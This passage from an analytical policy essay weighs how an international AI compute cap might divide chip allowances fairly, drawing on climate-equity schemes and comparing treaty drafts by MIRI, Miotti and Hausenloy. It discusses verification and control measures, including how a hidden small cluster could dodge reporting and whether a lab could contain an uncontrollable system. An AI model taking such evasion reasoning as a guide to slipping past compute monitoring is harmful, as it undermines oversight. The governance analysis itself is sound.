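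The United States would not have to give up any computing power if the world total grew fast enough. The total would have to reach 1.9 times its present size by the halfway point and 17 times by the convergence date. If convergence took ten years, that would mean growth of about 33 per cent a year, which is much slower than the recent rate but not a freeze.

China's allowance depends on the total. Its share rises from 10 to 13.5 per cent by the halfway point in every case, but if the total halves, its allowance falls from 1.7 million to 1.2 million. China would have to cut back whenever the total at the halfway point was less than about three quarters of today's. The plan could therefore require cuts from the second-largest holder of chips, even though governments adopted it to let latecomers grow.

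If the world total stayed fixed, every country would be entitled to about two H100-equivalents per thousand people on the convergence date. India, with some 1.47 billion people, could hold 3.0 million, more than four times the American allowance. That ratio would be the same for any world total, because it depends only on population. The allowance would only permit India to hold the chips. India would still have to buy and power them, but if the agreement allowed trading, it could sell the permits it could not use.

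These stock limits do not determine how large a model anyone may train. The formula for the length of a training run implies that the United States could repeat Grok 4's estimated run in about 20 days with its final allowance of 0.7 million chips, and China could do it in about six days with its halfway allowance of 2.3 million. If China used all of those chips for 180 days, it could complete a run 29 times as large. These times assume that chips across a whole country could work together as efficiently as chips in one data centre, so real runs would take longer. Even so, governments that wanted to stop larger models would need to agree on a separate training limit. They could set the same limit for every country while chip stocks converged.

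### How the convergence date decides who gains

An early convergence date favours countries whose population share exceeds their starting share, and a late date favours the others. Suppose the world total stays fixed, w rises evenly, and officials compare allowances in the fifth year of three schedules.

| Allowance in year five (millions of H100-equivalents) | 5-year schedule | 10-year schedule | 20-year schedule |
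|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| China | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| All others | 13.5 | 8.3 | 5.7 |

The date matters far more to the United States and the smaller holders than to China, whose allowance differs by less than a million between the fastest and slowest schedules. The formula also matters. Halfway through a ten-year schedule, the Institute's rule with a = 4 would leave the United States with 8.7 million instead of 6.5 million, a difference larger than China's present stock.

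The Climate Change Authority's *Sharing the global emissions budget* calculates the effect for Australia, a country with high emissions per person. The authority, which advises the Australian government, looked at a world emissions budget for 2013 to 2050. Australia would get 1.2 per cent of the budget if rights converged in 2050, but only 0.4 per cent if every person had equal rights from the start. Australia was already producing 1.2 per cent of world emissions, so convergence by 2050 would have let it keep about its existing share.

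Part of the reason is probably that a shrinking total is largest in the early years, when allowances are still based mostly on the old shares. Under an AI cap that contracted as it converged, the United States would likewise have its largest share when the most computing power was available.

Convergence gradually makes disputes over the starting figures matter less, because an error in e changes a country's share by only (1 − w) of the error's size. If negotiators used the ownership estimate for China, about 5 per cent, instead of the location estimate of 10 per cent, China's halfway share would be 11.0 per cent instead of 13.5 per cent. On the convergence date, both estimates would give the same share. Disputes over how many H100-equivalents a Huawei chip represents would continue to matter, because inspectors would need an answer every time they counted a country's stock.

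### Variants and their effect on the shares

Some fast-growing developing countries already had emissions per person close to the world average. Simple convergence would have required them to stop growing almost at once or buy permits. In a 2008 review for the Australian government, the economist Ross Garnaut proposed letting their allowances grow for a transitional period at half the rate of their economies, while developed countries cut faster to make room. The Climate Change Authority found that this reduced Australia's share of the budget to 1.0 per cent.

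Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss (2006), in *Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)*, tackled the same problem by delaying the start for developing countries. Industrialised countries begin to converge immediately. A developing country begins only when its emissions per person reach a set percentage of the world average, and then has the same number of years as industrialised countries to reach the common level. Until then it may accept voluntary targets. The delay also deals with the complaint that the original plan gives the poorest countries more permits than they need. Höhne and colleagues calculated that the world could stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million if countries joined at roughly the world average and converged on about 3 tonnes per person within 40 years. A looser limit of 650 parts per million would let countries wait until they were 50 per cent above the average.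 According to the Climate Change Authority, the method gives some of the higher-emitting developing countries no extra room under tighter climate limits.

If this variant were applied to computing power, with the threshold at the world average of about two H100-equivalents per thousand people, China could add some 1.2 million H100-equivalents before its duties began. India and most other countries would have no limit yet, and no surplus permits to sell. The United States would face more uncertainty. In Wittmann and Wolfsteiner's equations for the method, the countries above the threshold divide whatever the others have not used. The American allowance would therefore depend on how quickly those other countries bought chips, and nobody could calculate it years ahead.

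Greenhouse Development Rights, a framework from the research groups EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute, divides the work of cutting emissions instead of the right to emit. Its designers exempt income below a development threshold of about $7,500 per person per year. They measure a country's capacity by its income above that line and its responsibility by its emissions since 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the line. The average of the two measures is the country's share of the world's task. In the 2010 version the United States had 32 per cent, the European Union 25, China 6.6 and India 0.8. The allowance is

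allowance = expected emissions − country's share × (expected world emissions − B)

A rich country's allowance can fall below zero, and it must then pay for cuts elsewhere. The Climate Change Authority points out that such methods need a forecast of what would happen without a treaty, which becomes harder to make as more countries act.

That dependence on forecasts is a much bigger problem for AI because computing power is growing so rapidly. Suppose that a treaty held world compute at 17.1 million when another year of growth at the recent rate would have raised it to 56 million. The United States would have been on course for about 41 million. With its 2010 share of 32 per cent, it would give up 13 million and keep 28 million, more than the cap for the whole world. China would keep 3 million, and all other countries' allowances would have to total minus 14 million. The formula fails because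 computing power is much more concentrated than income or emissions. Drafters could keep an exempt minimum but would have to build a new index from data on AI.

In 1997 Brazil proposed that countries share emission cuts according to their relative responsibility for global warming (Baumert, Blanchard and colleagues, 2002, *Building on the Kyoto Protocol*). According to the Global Commons Institute, Brazil measured responsibility by each country's accumulated emissions, which shifted the burden towards countries that had industrialised early. The United States, with an average of 3 per cent of the world's people over the previous century and a half, had produced just under 35 per cent of accumulated industrial carbon dioxide. Brazil would have had almost no responsibility well into the future.

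Brazil's rule would do little for latecomers in AI, because the history is so short. Epoch AI's location estimate counts nearly all the AI compute that countries have installed since 2022, so the United States' share of accumulated compute is about the same as its present share, 72 per cent. When each country's share of the cuts equals its share of the holdings, every country cuts by the same percentage, and the allowances are the same as under grandfathering. If the world total halved, the United States would give up 6.2 million of its 12.3 million H100-equivalents and China 0.9 million of its 1.7 million.

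## The case for one limit for every country, with compensation in access and money

Supporters of a single limit argue that an AI system nobody can control would endanger every country, whoever built it. They would therefore compensate latecomers instead of letting them catch up.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that opposes building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make such a system share human values, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping. They cite a 2023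 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent put the chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

On this reasoning, every exemption adds risk. If each of n projects has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10 per cent, the combined risk is 27 per cent for three projects and 41 per cent for five. Projects that relied on the same flawed method would tend to fail together, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

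Scher and colleagues also think a partial halt would fail quickly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are a strong argument against an open-ended exemption like Kyoto's, but a weaker one against letting latecomers grow to a point below the limit, since the latecomers would never reach the level that Scher and colleagues fear.

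### What MIRI's draft would limit

The training rules are the same for every party.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues chose a lower figure to leave a margin in case training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 21 times the permitted amount and training Grok 4 took 500 times.

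A low limit is better for latecomers than a high one. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 H100s could complete the largest permitted run in 11.7 days, on Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about chip speed. At the 2025 price they give, about $500,000 for 16 chips, those 1,000 would cost about $31 million. The same chips would need 16 years for a run of Grok 4's size. A small country could therefore train a model as large as any new model the United States could train under the limit.

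To enforce the limit, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, and each country would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate its clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone who hid a cluster of that size could carry out a run that should have been reported, but a banned run would be impractical. According to the paper, inspectors would probably find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily and clusters of fewer than 100 only with difficulty.

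The 16-chip rule does not cap a country's total. Parties could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, so both a latecomer and the United States could increase their stocks. The agreement's governing council could limit the world's yearly chip production, but the draft has no rule for dividing the chips among countries, so richer buyers would have the advantage.

Sales of chip-making equipment, however, would need the consent of every council member, because a country could otherwise join the agreement, build factories, withdraw and then produce chips for years. The precaution makes sense, but it would also help keep the chip industry in the countries that have it now.

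Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well, since the FLOP needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. After n years at that rate, a run of

10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ

If training methods kept improving, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years, close to the size that needs no approval. The proposal would therefore restrict work that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on faster or more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or share the banned research.

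### Who decides, and when the halt would end

The training limits are the same for every country, but countries would not have equal control over them. The governing council would at first consist of the United States and China, acting by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Together they could amend the agreement without a vote by the other parties, who could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* described the council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries.

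An Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model in India would need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Yet a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected secret site, would need the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. The two countries would still watch each other through their intelligence services.

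Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it can act quickly and because no agreement could work without those two countries. But a larger council could also act quickly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and gives each party one vote in a conference that sets policy. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. If the council cannot agree on an urgent change within 24 hours, a majority vote decides. This would give latecomers some control over a limit that binds them.

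MIRI's agreement has no end date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years, alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend;
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
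- a cautious development project exists under global monitoring.

Governments might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions is in the draft articles, and MIRI leaves the details open. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could keep the halt in force after everyone else wanted to end it. Latecomers under the draft would have no fixed date for the end of the halt, whereas developing countries under the Montreal Protocol knew the year in which their special terms would expire.

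### Models that already exceed the limit

Scher and colleagues would let owners keep using models trained before the agreement, however much compute went into them. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The owner of such a model could also train it further, using up to 10²³ FLOP per run. Testing by the technical body would not give other countries access to a model unless its owner consented.

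If existing models may be kept, applying the same limit to every country would preserve the lead of those that already have large models. Suppose that when the agreement takes effect, a company in one country owns a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and another country has no large models. Both countries are then limited to training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The first country keeps a model trained with 500 times the permitted amount, while the second may not train anything comparable during the halt. This is grandfathering applied to models, even though the draft sets no national quotas.

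The authors defend the exemption on practical grounds and do not argue that the inequality is fair. Many developers have already published their models' weights, so governments could not stop people from using the models. The models are also economically valuable. And as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer merely by being run.

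Openly released models do reduce the inequality, because any country with enough chips could download and run them. The best are only months behind the frontier, so the 500-fold gap in training compute overstates the leaders' real advantage, but a freeze would make the months-long lag permanent.

The third reason is weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Scher and colleagues themselves say that once models can substantially automate AI development, an agreement must control their use as well as their training. An agreement signed today might therefore have to restrict the use of the leaders' best models, which would also narrow the gap with latecomers.

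An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), is much harsher on existing models. It would have every state ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of military and civilian systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. As worded, the ban applies to GPT-4 and everything larger, with no exception for models that already existed.

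Miotti's rule would leave countries more equal, because the leaders would lose their best models as well as the right to train new ones. It would also be far more expensive and harder to enforce. Governments would have to shut down services that people use every day and remove published weights from private computers, which Scher and colleagues consider infeasible. The cost has risen since 2023 because many more models now exceed the limit.

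A compromise would be to exempt existing models if their owners offer them to every party on the same terms. Latecomers would still be unable to build their own frontier models, but they would have equal use of the existing ones. Neither draft includes such a condition.

### An exempt international laboratory

Some supporters of a uniform limit would make one exception. *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper by Miotti, proposes that only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) be allowed to develop AI above 10²⁴ FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. The treaty text contains no such exemption, but it commits states to negotiate over an agency that would research powerful AI and learn how to control it.

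In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that the laboratory's researchers begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would slowly increase the models' capability if they succeeded, and stop and wait for a breakthrough if they failed. They would work in a highly secure facility cut off from the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore. Member states would share the benefits, so a country with no AI industry would have a stake in the world's most advanced project.

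The argument for a cap is also an argument against exempting MAGIC. If nobody knows how to build a system safely above the limit, neither does an international laboratory, and physical security may not contain a system that its builders cannot control. If going above the limit is safe, other countries will ask why they may not do so for their own purposes. An exemption would also weaken the simple message that certain systems are too dangerous for anyone to build.

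Hausenloy and colleagues can reply that the danger depends partly on haste, and that a laboratory without competitors could stop more easily than a company in a race. That is an advantage, but only if the laboratory's staff recognise danger in time, and Hausenloy and colleagues say that current models often have capabilities their developers did not expect. Exempting a laboratory would be easier to justify once researchers had found a reliable method. Scher and colleagues take roughly this position, since their conditions for ending the halt include a globally monitored project.

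Another way to reduce the risk is to cap the laboratory too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a treaty by Tolga Bilge under which a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, but nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would let the laboratory do training runs slightly larger than GPT-4's.

The four drafts compare as follows.

| Draft | Existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Who controls the limit | Terms for sharing benefits |
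|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Use continues | The United States and China | Access to chips and permitted AI |
| *A Tentative Draft* | Use continues | A 15-member council | The same, with voluntary funding |
| Miotti, treaty | Possession and use banned | Yearly conference, later an agency | A duty to cooperate in good faith |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Laboratory starts from models at GPT-4's level | The consortium | Equitable sharing among members |

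### What latecomers would receive

The drafts are far more precise about what countries must give up than about what they would get in return. MIRI's main offer is access, which would let parties own AI chips, run existing models and buy more hardware under supervision, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-parties. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology to countries that renounce the weapons.

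But many latecomers can already buy AI services and at least some chips, so MIRI's offer is mainly a promise that they will not lose what they have. To count as compensation, access would have to go further, for example by guaranteeing poorer countries a quantity of computing at a reduced price.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest one way to do this: an optional "compute bank", a central stock of chips that members could use remotely while its operators monitored what they did. If the United States contributed 5 per cent of its estimated 12.3 million H100-equivalents, the bank would have about 600,000. Countries other than the United States and China have roughly 3.1 million between them, so the contribution would raise the computing power available to them by a fifth. These figures are illustrative, as Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose a size.

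The drafts contain less detail about money. In MIRI's draft, only council members would pay the regular budget, so latecomers would contribute nothing to it, but they would also receive nothing from it. *A Tentative Draft* would charge every party on a scale derived from UN dues and accept voluntary contributions for safety research and for helping members benefit from safe AI. Miotti's treaty only obliges states to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of AI globally. None of the drafts has anything like the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of compliance.

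The research ban in MIRI's draft would limit technical help. American engineers could not teach colleagues in other countries any training method on the banned list. They could still help with applications, since MIRI encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specialised uses. Such help may be worth more than the right to train a large model to a country that wants better hospitals, but it would be a poor substitute for a country that wants its own AI industry.

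Several latecomers could also pool their chips and, with the inspectors' approval, train a shared public model of up to 10²⁴ FLOP suited to their own languages and needs. Scher and colleagues sketch a path towards their agreement in which governments pool resources early, so that countries can benefit from AI without paying for fully independent programmes.

MAGIC would share its results in a similar way. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific discoveries, perhaps extending the work of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. Discoveries are easy to share because one more country can use them at almost no cost. If MAGIC later built systems that could do much of the world's paid work, members would have to divide large profits. Hausenloy and colleagues say the division should be equitable but give no formula.

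Latecomers would also need different kinds of compensation. A state with almost no chips would give up few near-term options, so cheap access might leave it better off than before. China would give up a real chance of catching up, and MIRI's draft compensates it with power over the agreement, through a seat and a veto on the council. India and other middle powers might fare worst, because they have ambitions to build AI but no guaranteed seat.

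The argument for compensating latecomers in this way also rests on the harm they would avoid. Hausenloy and colleagues think developing countries are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI, while having little influence over the companies that build it. If so, a halt would itself benefit those countries. But the leading countries would benefit too, so this doesn't settle how negotiators should divide the costs.

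### Paying for compensation with tradable permits

Joel Christoph has proposed risk-weighted tradable permits for computing power, with auctions that would fund poorer countries. In a permit system, officials fix a total and issue permits that add up to it, and anyone who uses computing power must hold enough of them. Risk weighting makes a dangerous use cost more permits than a safe one. In its simplest form the rule is

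permits needed = computing capacity × risk weight

If running an approved model had a weight of 1 and monitored training a weight of 3, a company with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 10,000 permits to run an approved model or 30,000 to do monitored training. Users who valued permits less could sell them to those who valued them more.

An auction could raise a useful amount of money at a modest price. Suppose each of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents needed one permit a year, and each permit sold for $1,000. The auction would raise $17.1 billion a year, including about $12.3 billion from users of chips in the United States. If officials divided all the money by population among countries other than the United States and China, they would receive about $2.60 per person. India would get about $3.8 billion a year, enough to buy about 120,000 H100s at the 2025 price. The permit price,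 the weights and the method of division are invented for this example.

The auction would have two advantages over donations. The money would not depend on rich countries' parliaments voting for aid every year, and the largest users of computing power would pay most of it. But income would fall if demand for permits fell, so poorer countries could not count on a fixed sum. They would also depend on whichever body ran the auction and divided the proceeds. Under contraction and convergence with trading, by contrast, poorer countries would own the permits and could choose whether to sell them.

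Permits would fit a uniform training limit only if buyers could not use them to exceed it. A company might buy enough permits to run millions of chips, but if it could also buy the right to train beyond 10²⁴ FLOP, the richest developers would pay to go past the danger point. Permits would therefore have to ration only the computing that the limit allows.

### The risk that access could be withdrawn

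A country that accepts access to advanced AI instead of building its own has to trust the provider. A company can close an account, and a government can stop exports. The United States already restricts China's access to AI chips, so latecomers have good reason to take the risk of being cut off seriously.

MIRI's draft would give the council more ways to cut countries off. Inspectors' tools could include a mechanism that lets the council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. After a violation, the council could require a country to surrender hardware. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or have them made permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues add that the parties could deny outsiders remote access to chips and models.

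These powers exist because a halt would not last if a country could collect chips as a member and then leave with them. But the council could also use these powers in an unrelated dispute. Its only two members would be the United States and China, so there would be no neutral vote to stop them from agreeing on terms that suited them both at the expense of others. Latecomers would have more protection under the 15-member council in *A Tentative Draft*.

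Hardware could also provide some protection. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would work only while several parties kept renewing the chips' licences, so that the others could disable the chips of a country that withdrew. Engineers could perhaps do the reverse and build chips that keep working unless several parties agree to switch them off, so that no single supplier could cut off a customer. Governments could also put shared data centres in neutral countries. Both ideas extend the draft, and the necessary chip security does not yet exist. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would take two to five more years to develop.

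The best reply to the fear of dependence is that a freeze would keep a copy of a leading model useful for longer. At present, a country that obtains such a copy falls behind again within months because the supplier keeps improving its own. While a freeze held, the copy would remain nearly as good as any model in the world, and nobody could take back weights that the country had downloaded onto its own machines. A single transfer at the start could therefore provide lasting access, which annual aid cannot guarantee.

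This reply works only if the leaders are willing to hand over their models. They may refuse for commercial reasons, or because wider distribution would make it easier to misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between including every country and keeping dangerous technology secure. Leaders would have the most reason to keep control of the models that latecomers would most want to own, and to offer them only as a monitored service.

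Even a country with its own copy would need chips to run it. AI chips typically last only a few years, and under MIRI's draft a latecomer could import the equipment to make replacements only if both the United States and China agreed.

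## The case for letting latecomers grow while leaders cut

Under a single limit with compensation, latecomers would receive services and money while the leaders kept most of the chips and the best models. Supporters of convergence object that the leaders have no special right to that advantage and should cut back to make room for latecomers. Philosophers and campaigners developed this argument for greenhouse gases. Governments and campaigners have applied parts of it to AI, but nobody appears to have published a full version for an AI cap.

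### Equal claims and basic needs in climate ethics

*Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), by Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, argued for equal shares per person. It responded to the World Resources Institute, an American research group that had ranked India, China and Brazil among the largest sources of greenhouse gases. Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, and the Institute had in effect credited each country with a share of that absorption in proportion to its emissions, which gave the biggest polluters the most credit. Agarwal and Narain divided the absorption by population instead. By their count, India emitted less than its share, so it was not to blame for the build-up of greenhouse gases. They proposed that countries above their share pay those below it.

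The argument for letting latecomers grow begins with the fact that nobody made the atmosphere. The philosopher Peter Singer reasoned in *One World* (2002) that equal shares per person are the natural starting point for dividing such a resource if nobody can show a better claim to it.

Henry Shue, an American philosopher, argued from need in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Some economists wanted governments to cut emissions wherever it cost least, whatever the source. Shue replied that the cheapest cut might come from a poor farmer's rice field, and that it is unfair to ask some people to give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries. He suggested giving poor people a minimum allowance that nobody could buy from them, and letting a market distribute the rest. Unlike Agarwal and Narain's principle, Shue's therefore permits much inequality above the minimum.

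### Grandfathering and its defenders

Grandfathering, which sets allowances by existing use, has few supporters among philosophers. Simon Caney wrote in *Justice and the Distribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) that he knew of none. Critics object that it gives the largest allowances to those who have already used the most, and that a country's past use is a poor guide to what its people need.

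Luc Bovens defended basing allowances on past emissions in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). He drew on John Locke's argument that people may acquire unowned resources by working on them, provided they leave enough and as good for others. Bovens argued that early emitters used the atmosphere when there was plenty of room, invested on that basis, and keep some claim now that room is scarce. Carl Knight defended a weaker view in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014), treating past emissions as one reason among several for a larger allowance. Contraction and convergence is a compromise of this kind, since existing shares count for less each year.

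Locke's argument suits AI chips better than air in one respect, because chip owners bought manufactured goods and took nothing from a natural stock. But the American government has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, which partly explains China's small share. If negotiators set allowances by current holdings, they would turn a trade restriction into a lasting entitlement. Chinese diplomats could fairly object that the United States had not met Locke's condition of leaving "enough and as good" for others.

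Owners also have a claim because they bought equipment when its use was allowed and expected to keep using it. That claim is stronger for a power station, which runs for decades, than for a short-lived AI chip. A transition of about five years would let most owners recover what they spent. Protecting chips bought after governments had opened talks on a cap would be harder to defend.

### Contribution to the danger

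In climate ethics, past emissions matter partly because they have used up room. If the world can safely emit only a fixed total over time, equal shares leave each country with

remaining claim = population share × total budget − past emissions

A country that industrialised early may already have spent its share, in which case a latecomer's right to emit more follows from the subtraction.

Past training runs do not use up a shared budget the way past emissions do. OpenAI's training of GPT-4 did not reduce how much computing Kenya can safely do in 2027, and published research from those years made later training cheaper for everyone. The closest parallel to an emission is the release of a model's weights, because nobody can recall them and every copy remains available for misuse. By that measure China would be a major contributor, since its companies have released many of the strongest open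 models.

The leaders did, however, create much of the hazard, and they did so knowingly. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Early factory owners could plead ignorance of climate change, but AI developers cannot. Someone who stores explosives at home owes the neighbours protection, but the neighbours do not gain a right to store explosives too. Similarly, the leaders' responsibility is a good reason to charge the leading countries for inspections, safety research and compensation, but a poor reason to let others build the same systems.

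Campaigners in developing countries usually take the leaders' contribution to mean economic extraction rather than AI risk. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN by a civil-society coalition, cites the long-term harm of "extractivism in the digital economy" as a reason for differentiated duties. The coalition's later statement with the Global South Alliance, published in CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), argues that the South has supplied cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI without gaining control over it, and that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property have moved wealth north. If those charges are right, the leaders owe a debt whether or not AI is dangerous. The signatories want richer countries to repay it by funding AI infrastructure and models that people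 in the South direct. They do not ask for larger allowances under a cap.

### Ability to pay

The argument from ability to pay applies to AI with little change. The countries with the most chips are also among those with the most money and expertise, and they can bear costs that would hurt a poor state. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) cites the Kyoto Protocol and the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as a major example of international law that allows for such differences. It compares them with social and economic rights, which poorer states may fulfil gradually because hospitals and pensions cost money.

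That comparison applies to only some of the duties under an AI cap. A small state might need years and outside help to register data centres or train inspectors, so a later deadline for those tasks would be reasonable. Refraining from a giant training run takes no money or expertise, so even China has the means to comply, though it would give up a chance to catch up.

The sums proposed to help latecomers are small next to the leaders' resources. Narayanan and Danish, in a May 2026 brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, describe the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. The fund would help every country obtain a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in skills, computing power, data and models. Private investors put $3 billion into American AI about every four days in 2025.

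### Need and the amount of computing it supports

The proposed minimum resembles Shue's guaranteed allowance. Much useful AI runs far below the frontier, including translation, medical screening and teaching tools in local languages. A rough estimate shows how much hardware a country would need to give everyone basic use of a good existing model:

chips = people × tokens per person per day × 2A ÷ (r × 86,400)

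Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token. Suppose each of India's 1.47 billion people used 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 English words. If each H100 performed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a quarter of the rate assumed earlier for training, India would need about 109,000 H100s to run the model, before adding any margin for busy hours. That is less than 4 per cent of the 3.0 million it could hold under full convergence with a fixed world total.

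Need in this sense justifies only a low floor for poor countries, not equality or frontier training. But this result depends on what counts as basic use. AI agents that work for hours can read and write far more than a person chatting. At a million tokens per person per day, India would need about 11 million H100s, more than three times its converged allowance. If most paid work came to depend on agents, a government could argue that such use had become a necessity, as electricity did.

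Some countries may need more than a floor. A government that fears domination by a stronger rival, or the loss of its industries to foreign AI companies, needs to avoid falling too far behind. Because this need is relative, leaders can meet it by cutting as well as by letting others grow. It is perhaps the best moral argument for cuts by leaders, since they narrow the gap without creating new capability.

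Shue's principle also limits how leaders should cut. Hospitals and schools in the United States use AI too, and their patients and pupils have as much claim to necessities as anyone else. A fair cut would begin with computing for uses such as advertising and entertainment. Governments would have to decide which uses counted as luxuries, and companies often run luxury and essential uses on the same chips.

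Even for countries with unmet needs, more chips may not be the best use of money. According to a 2024 brief published by T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, countries that do not invest in AI computing may fall far behind, while those that do may take money from health and education and still fail. The brief's recommendations include shared regional facilities and smaller models for specific uses.

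### Whether computing power is a commons

The case for equal shares is harder to apply to AI. Agarwal and Narain could divide the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions equally because no one had produced it, but workers and companies made the world's AI chips, and the chips' owners bought them. Aircraft are also made and bought, and nobody proposes to divide them by population, even though people in poor countries fly less.

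Supporters can reasonably reply that under a cap, governments would be dividing up permission to use computing power, and no company manufactured that permission. It would be scarce only because every country had agreed to hold back, and each holder would expose the whole world to some risk. Everyone could therefore claim an equal share of the permits, just as Agarwal and Narain argued that everyone had an equal claim to the atmosphere. Governments already treat radio frequencies this way. Companies own their transmitters but need a public licence to broadcast on a given frequency, and the state can auction that licence.

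The radio example also weakens the case for moving hardware. If people have an equal claim to the value of the permits, an auction like the one Joel Christoph proposes could pay them their share without moving any chips. Supporters of convergence would answer that cash doesn't give a country independence or bargaining power. That answer is persuasive for countries with the engineers and electricity to use a large allowance, and less so for those without.

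Caney has another objection to equal emission rights, and it applies more strongly to chips. People value emissions for what they make possible, such as heating and transport, so there is little reason to equalise one input while ignoring income, climate and other resources. A chip without power, data or trained staff does even less for its owner than a permit to burn fuel. Equal allowances would also go to governments, and the formula would not ensure that ordinary citizens benefited.

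Together, these arguments support payments from the leaders and a protected minimum for the poor more strongly than they support equal national stocks. They give a latecomer a fair claim to more computing power within a safe total, but none of them justifies letting it train a system too dangerous for the leaders to train.

### What China has asked for

China's government has asked for equal treatment in AI since at least October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative called for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of size, strength or social system. It opposed technological monopolies and interference with supply chains, and called for human control of AI and risk-based testing.

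China then sponsored UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in building AI capacity, which governments adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. The resolution covers training, infrastructure and access, and sets no limits on AI. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China also proposed building computing infrastructure and helping the Global South use AI. In a report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, contributors describe these plans as balancing development with safety, and criticise export controls for reducing the scope for international cooperation.

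Chinese diplomats aim the demand for equality mainly at those controls. In December 2024, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that ideological barriers undermine the right of every country, especially developing countries, to use new technology "on an equal footing" (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024).

In the 2023 Initiative, China also asked for "equal rules" for all countries. Taken literally, that is closer to one limit for everyone than to a catch-up allowance, which would give latecomers looser rules than leaders. China could reconcile the two by arguing that equal rules are fair only between countries with equal means, but the Initiative doesn't make that argument about a cap. American negotiators could quote the phrase against a Chinese request for special terms.

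### What other developing countries have asked for

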